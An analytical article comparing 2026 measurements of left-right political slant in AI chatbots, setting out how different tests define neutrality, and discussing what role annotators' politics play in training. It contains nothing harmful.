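In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted their answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model (developer) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
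| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Most of the percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, which would mean that Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

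Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still leaned left more often than right. If xAI's rules for tutors were meant to move Grok to the right, they had not made it lean right overall by mid-2026. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, yet Arya's answers also leaned left, twelve times as often as right. On transgender rights, however, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. This looks like a targeted intervention, though the test can't show whether it came through annotators, example answers or the prompt.

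Other tests of Grok have produced conflicting results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Differences in version, prompt and method could all contribute. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several popular models a candidate-matching quiz from the 2022 election. They found the models centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

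Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers from four chatbots to election questions failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. A single poor source was enough for an answer to fail, so the 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were politically biased.

### What each test counts as neutral

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans perceived a stronger lean, but Democrats perceived one too, so partisan suspicion alone can't explain the result. Respondents perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

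The companies measure political bias in other ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of bias. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gives a model pairs of matching requests, one from the left and one from the right, and checks whether both get help of equal depth and quality. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5.

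| Source | An answer or model is neutral if |
|---|---|
| Washington Post | the answer includes arguments from both sides |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | readers perceive no lean |
| OpenAI | the answer avoids all five faults |
| Anthropic | opposing requests get equally good help |
| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | the article gives significant views in proportion and doesn't exaggerate fringe ones |
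| US order | the developer has encoded no ideological judgement that users can't see or didn't request |

These definitions explain much of the difference between the results. A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request passes Anthropic's test, but it can fail the Post's if it gives only the case against when someone asks about the subject. OpenAI's estimate covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political (an invented figure), a rate of 0.01% overall would be 1% of the political answers. That is still far below the Post's 80%, even though OpenAI also checks for one-sided coverage, which should catch many of the same answers. The remaining gap could come from the newer model, the choice of questions or the grader, which was one of OpenAI's own models.

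None of these standards is right for every question. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides would distort the facts. The objection has some merit on climate science, but not on taxes or the death penalty. Most Americans support the death penalty, and both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against it. An answer that presents both sides can also be slanted if it gives one side's best argument and the other's worst.

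### When an annotator's ideology is an error

Whether an annotator's politics are a source of bias depends on what she was supposed to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In "extension", annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. In "evidence", they help establish something independent of the developer, either a fact or what a community thinks. In "authority", they represent the public and have some right to decide how the model behaves.

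Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should say so. Suppose 100 annotators compare a direct answer with a polite refusal, and 65 prefer the direct answer.

Under extension, the developer's policy determines which annotators are wrong. If the policy is to answer factual questions directly, the 35 made mistakes, and if it is to avoid election disputes, the 65 did. An annotator's ideology matters only when it leads her away from the policy. xAI's rule against treating both sides as equal when they aren't would favour the direct answer here. xAI is responsible for any slant in that rule, but a tutor who preferred the refusal out of loyalty to either party would be doing the job badly.

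If annotators supply evidence about facts, anyone who says Donald Trump won the 2020 election is wrong, however many others agree. Developers can defend taking a majority vote with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 65% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But mistakes driven by party loyalty aren't independent. Members of the same party tend to make the same ones, so the majority answer depends on how many people the developer recruited from each party. Official records are better evidence of who won an election than any pool of annotators.

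If annotators supply evidence about community views, the 35 in the minority have made no error, because the developer wants to measure their preference too. A majority vote would discard the result, which is the 65 to 35 split. Bias enters when the pool of annotators differs from the community, for instance if only 20% of the public would prefer the refusal. Removing annotators who disagree with the researchers would make the measurement worse.

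Coyne recommends authority for this prompt. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but thinks that the choice between answering and refusing affects the public enough to require democratic input. The 35 would then have lost a legitimate vote. Their ideology would be no more an error than a voter's, if the developer had chosen the annotators at random from the public and agreed to be bound by the result. The representative samples in PRISM and Community Alignment only partly meet the first condition, and no developer is known to have agreed to be bound.

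A difficulty with this view is that a majority might vote for the model to refuse to answer, or to treat a false claim of victory as an open question. Coyne notes that annotators' discretion can be limited, so a developer could require accuracy and let the public decide only whether and how the model discusses the subject. Federal buyers have less choice, because a refusal to say who won would be hard to reconcile with the order's requirement of truthful answers to factual questions, even if a panel preferred it.

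He also sees reasons to keep the extension role. Companies have an interest in what their products output, and when they rely on their own judgement, it is clear whom to hold responsible. He warns of what he calls misattribution, in which a company presents its annotators as independent experts or public representatives while its own rules determine the outcome. Replacing the annotators with a model doesn't remove the problem. In constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, the developer usually chooses the principles, and pretraining influences how the model interprets them. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a body chosen to represent the public writes the principles instead.
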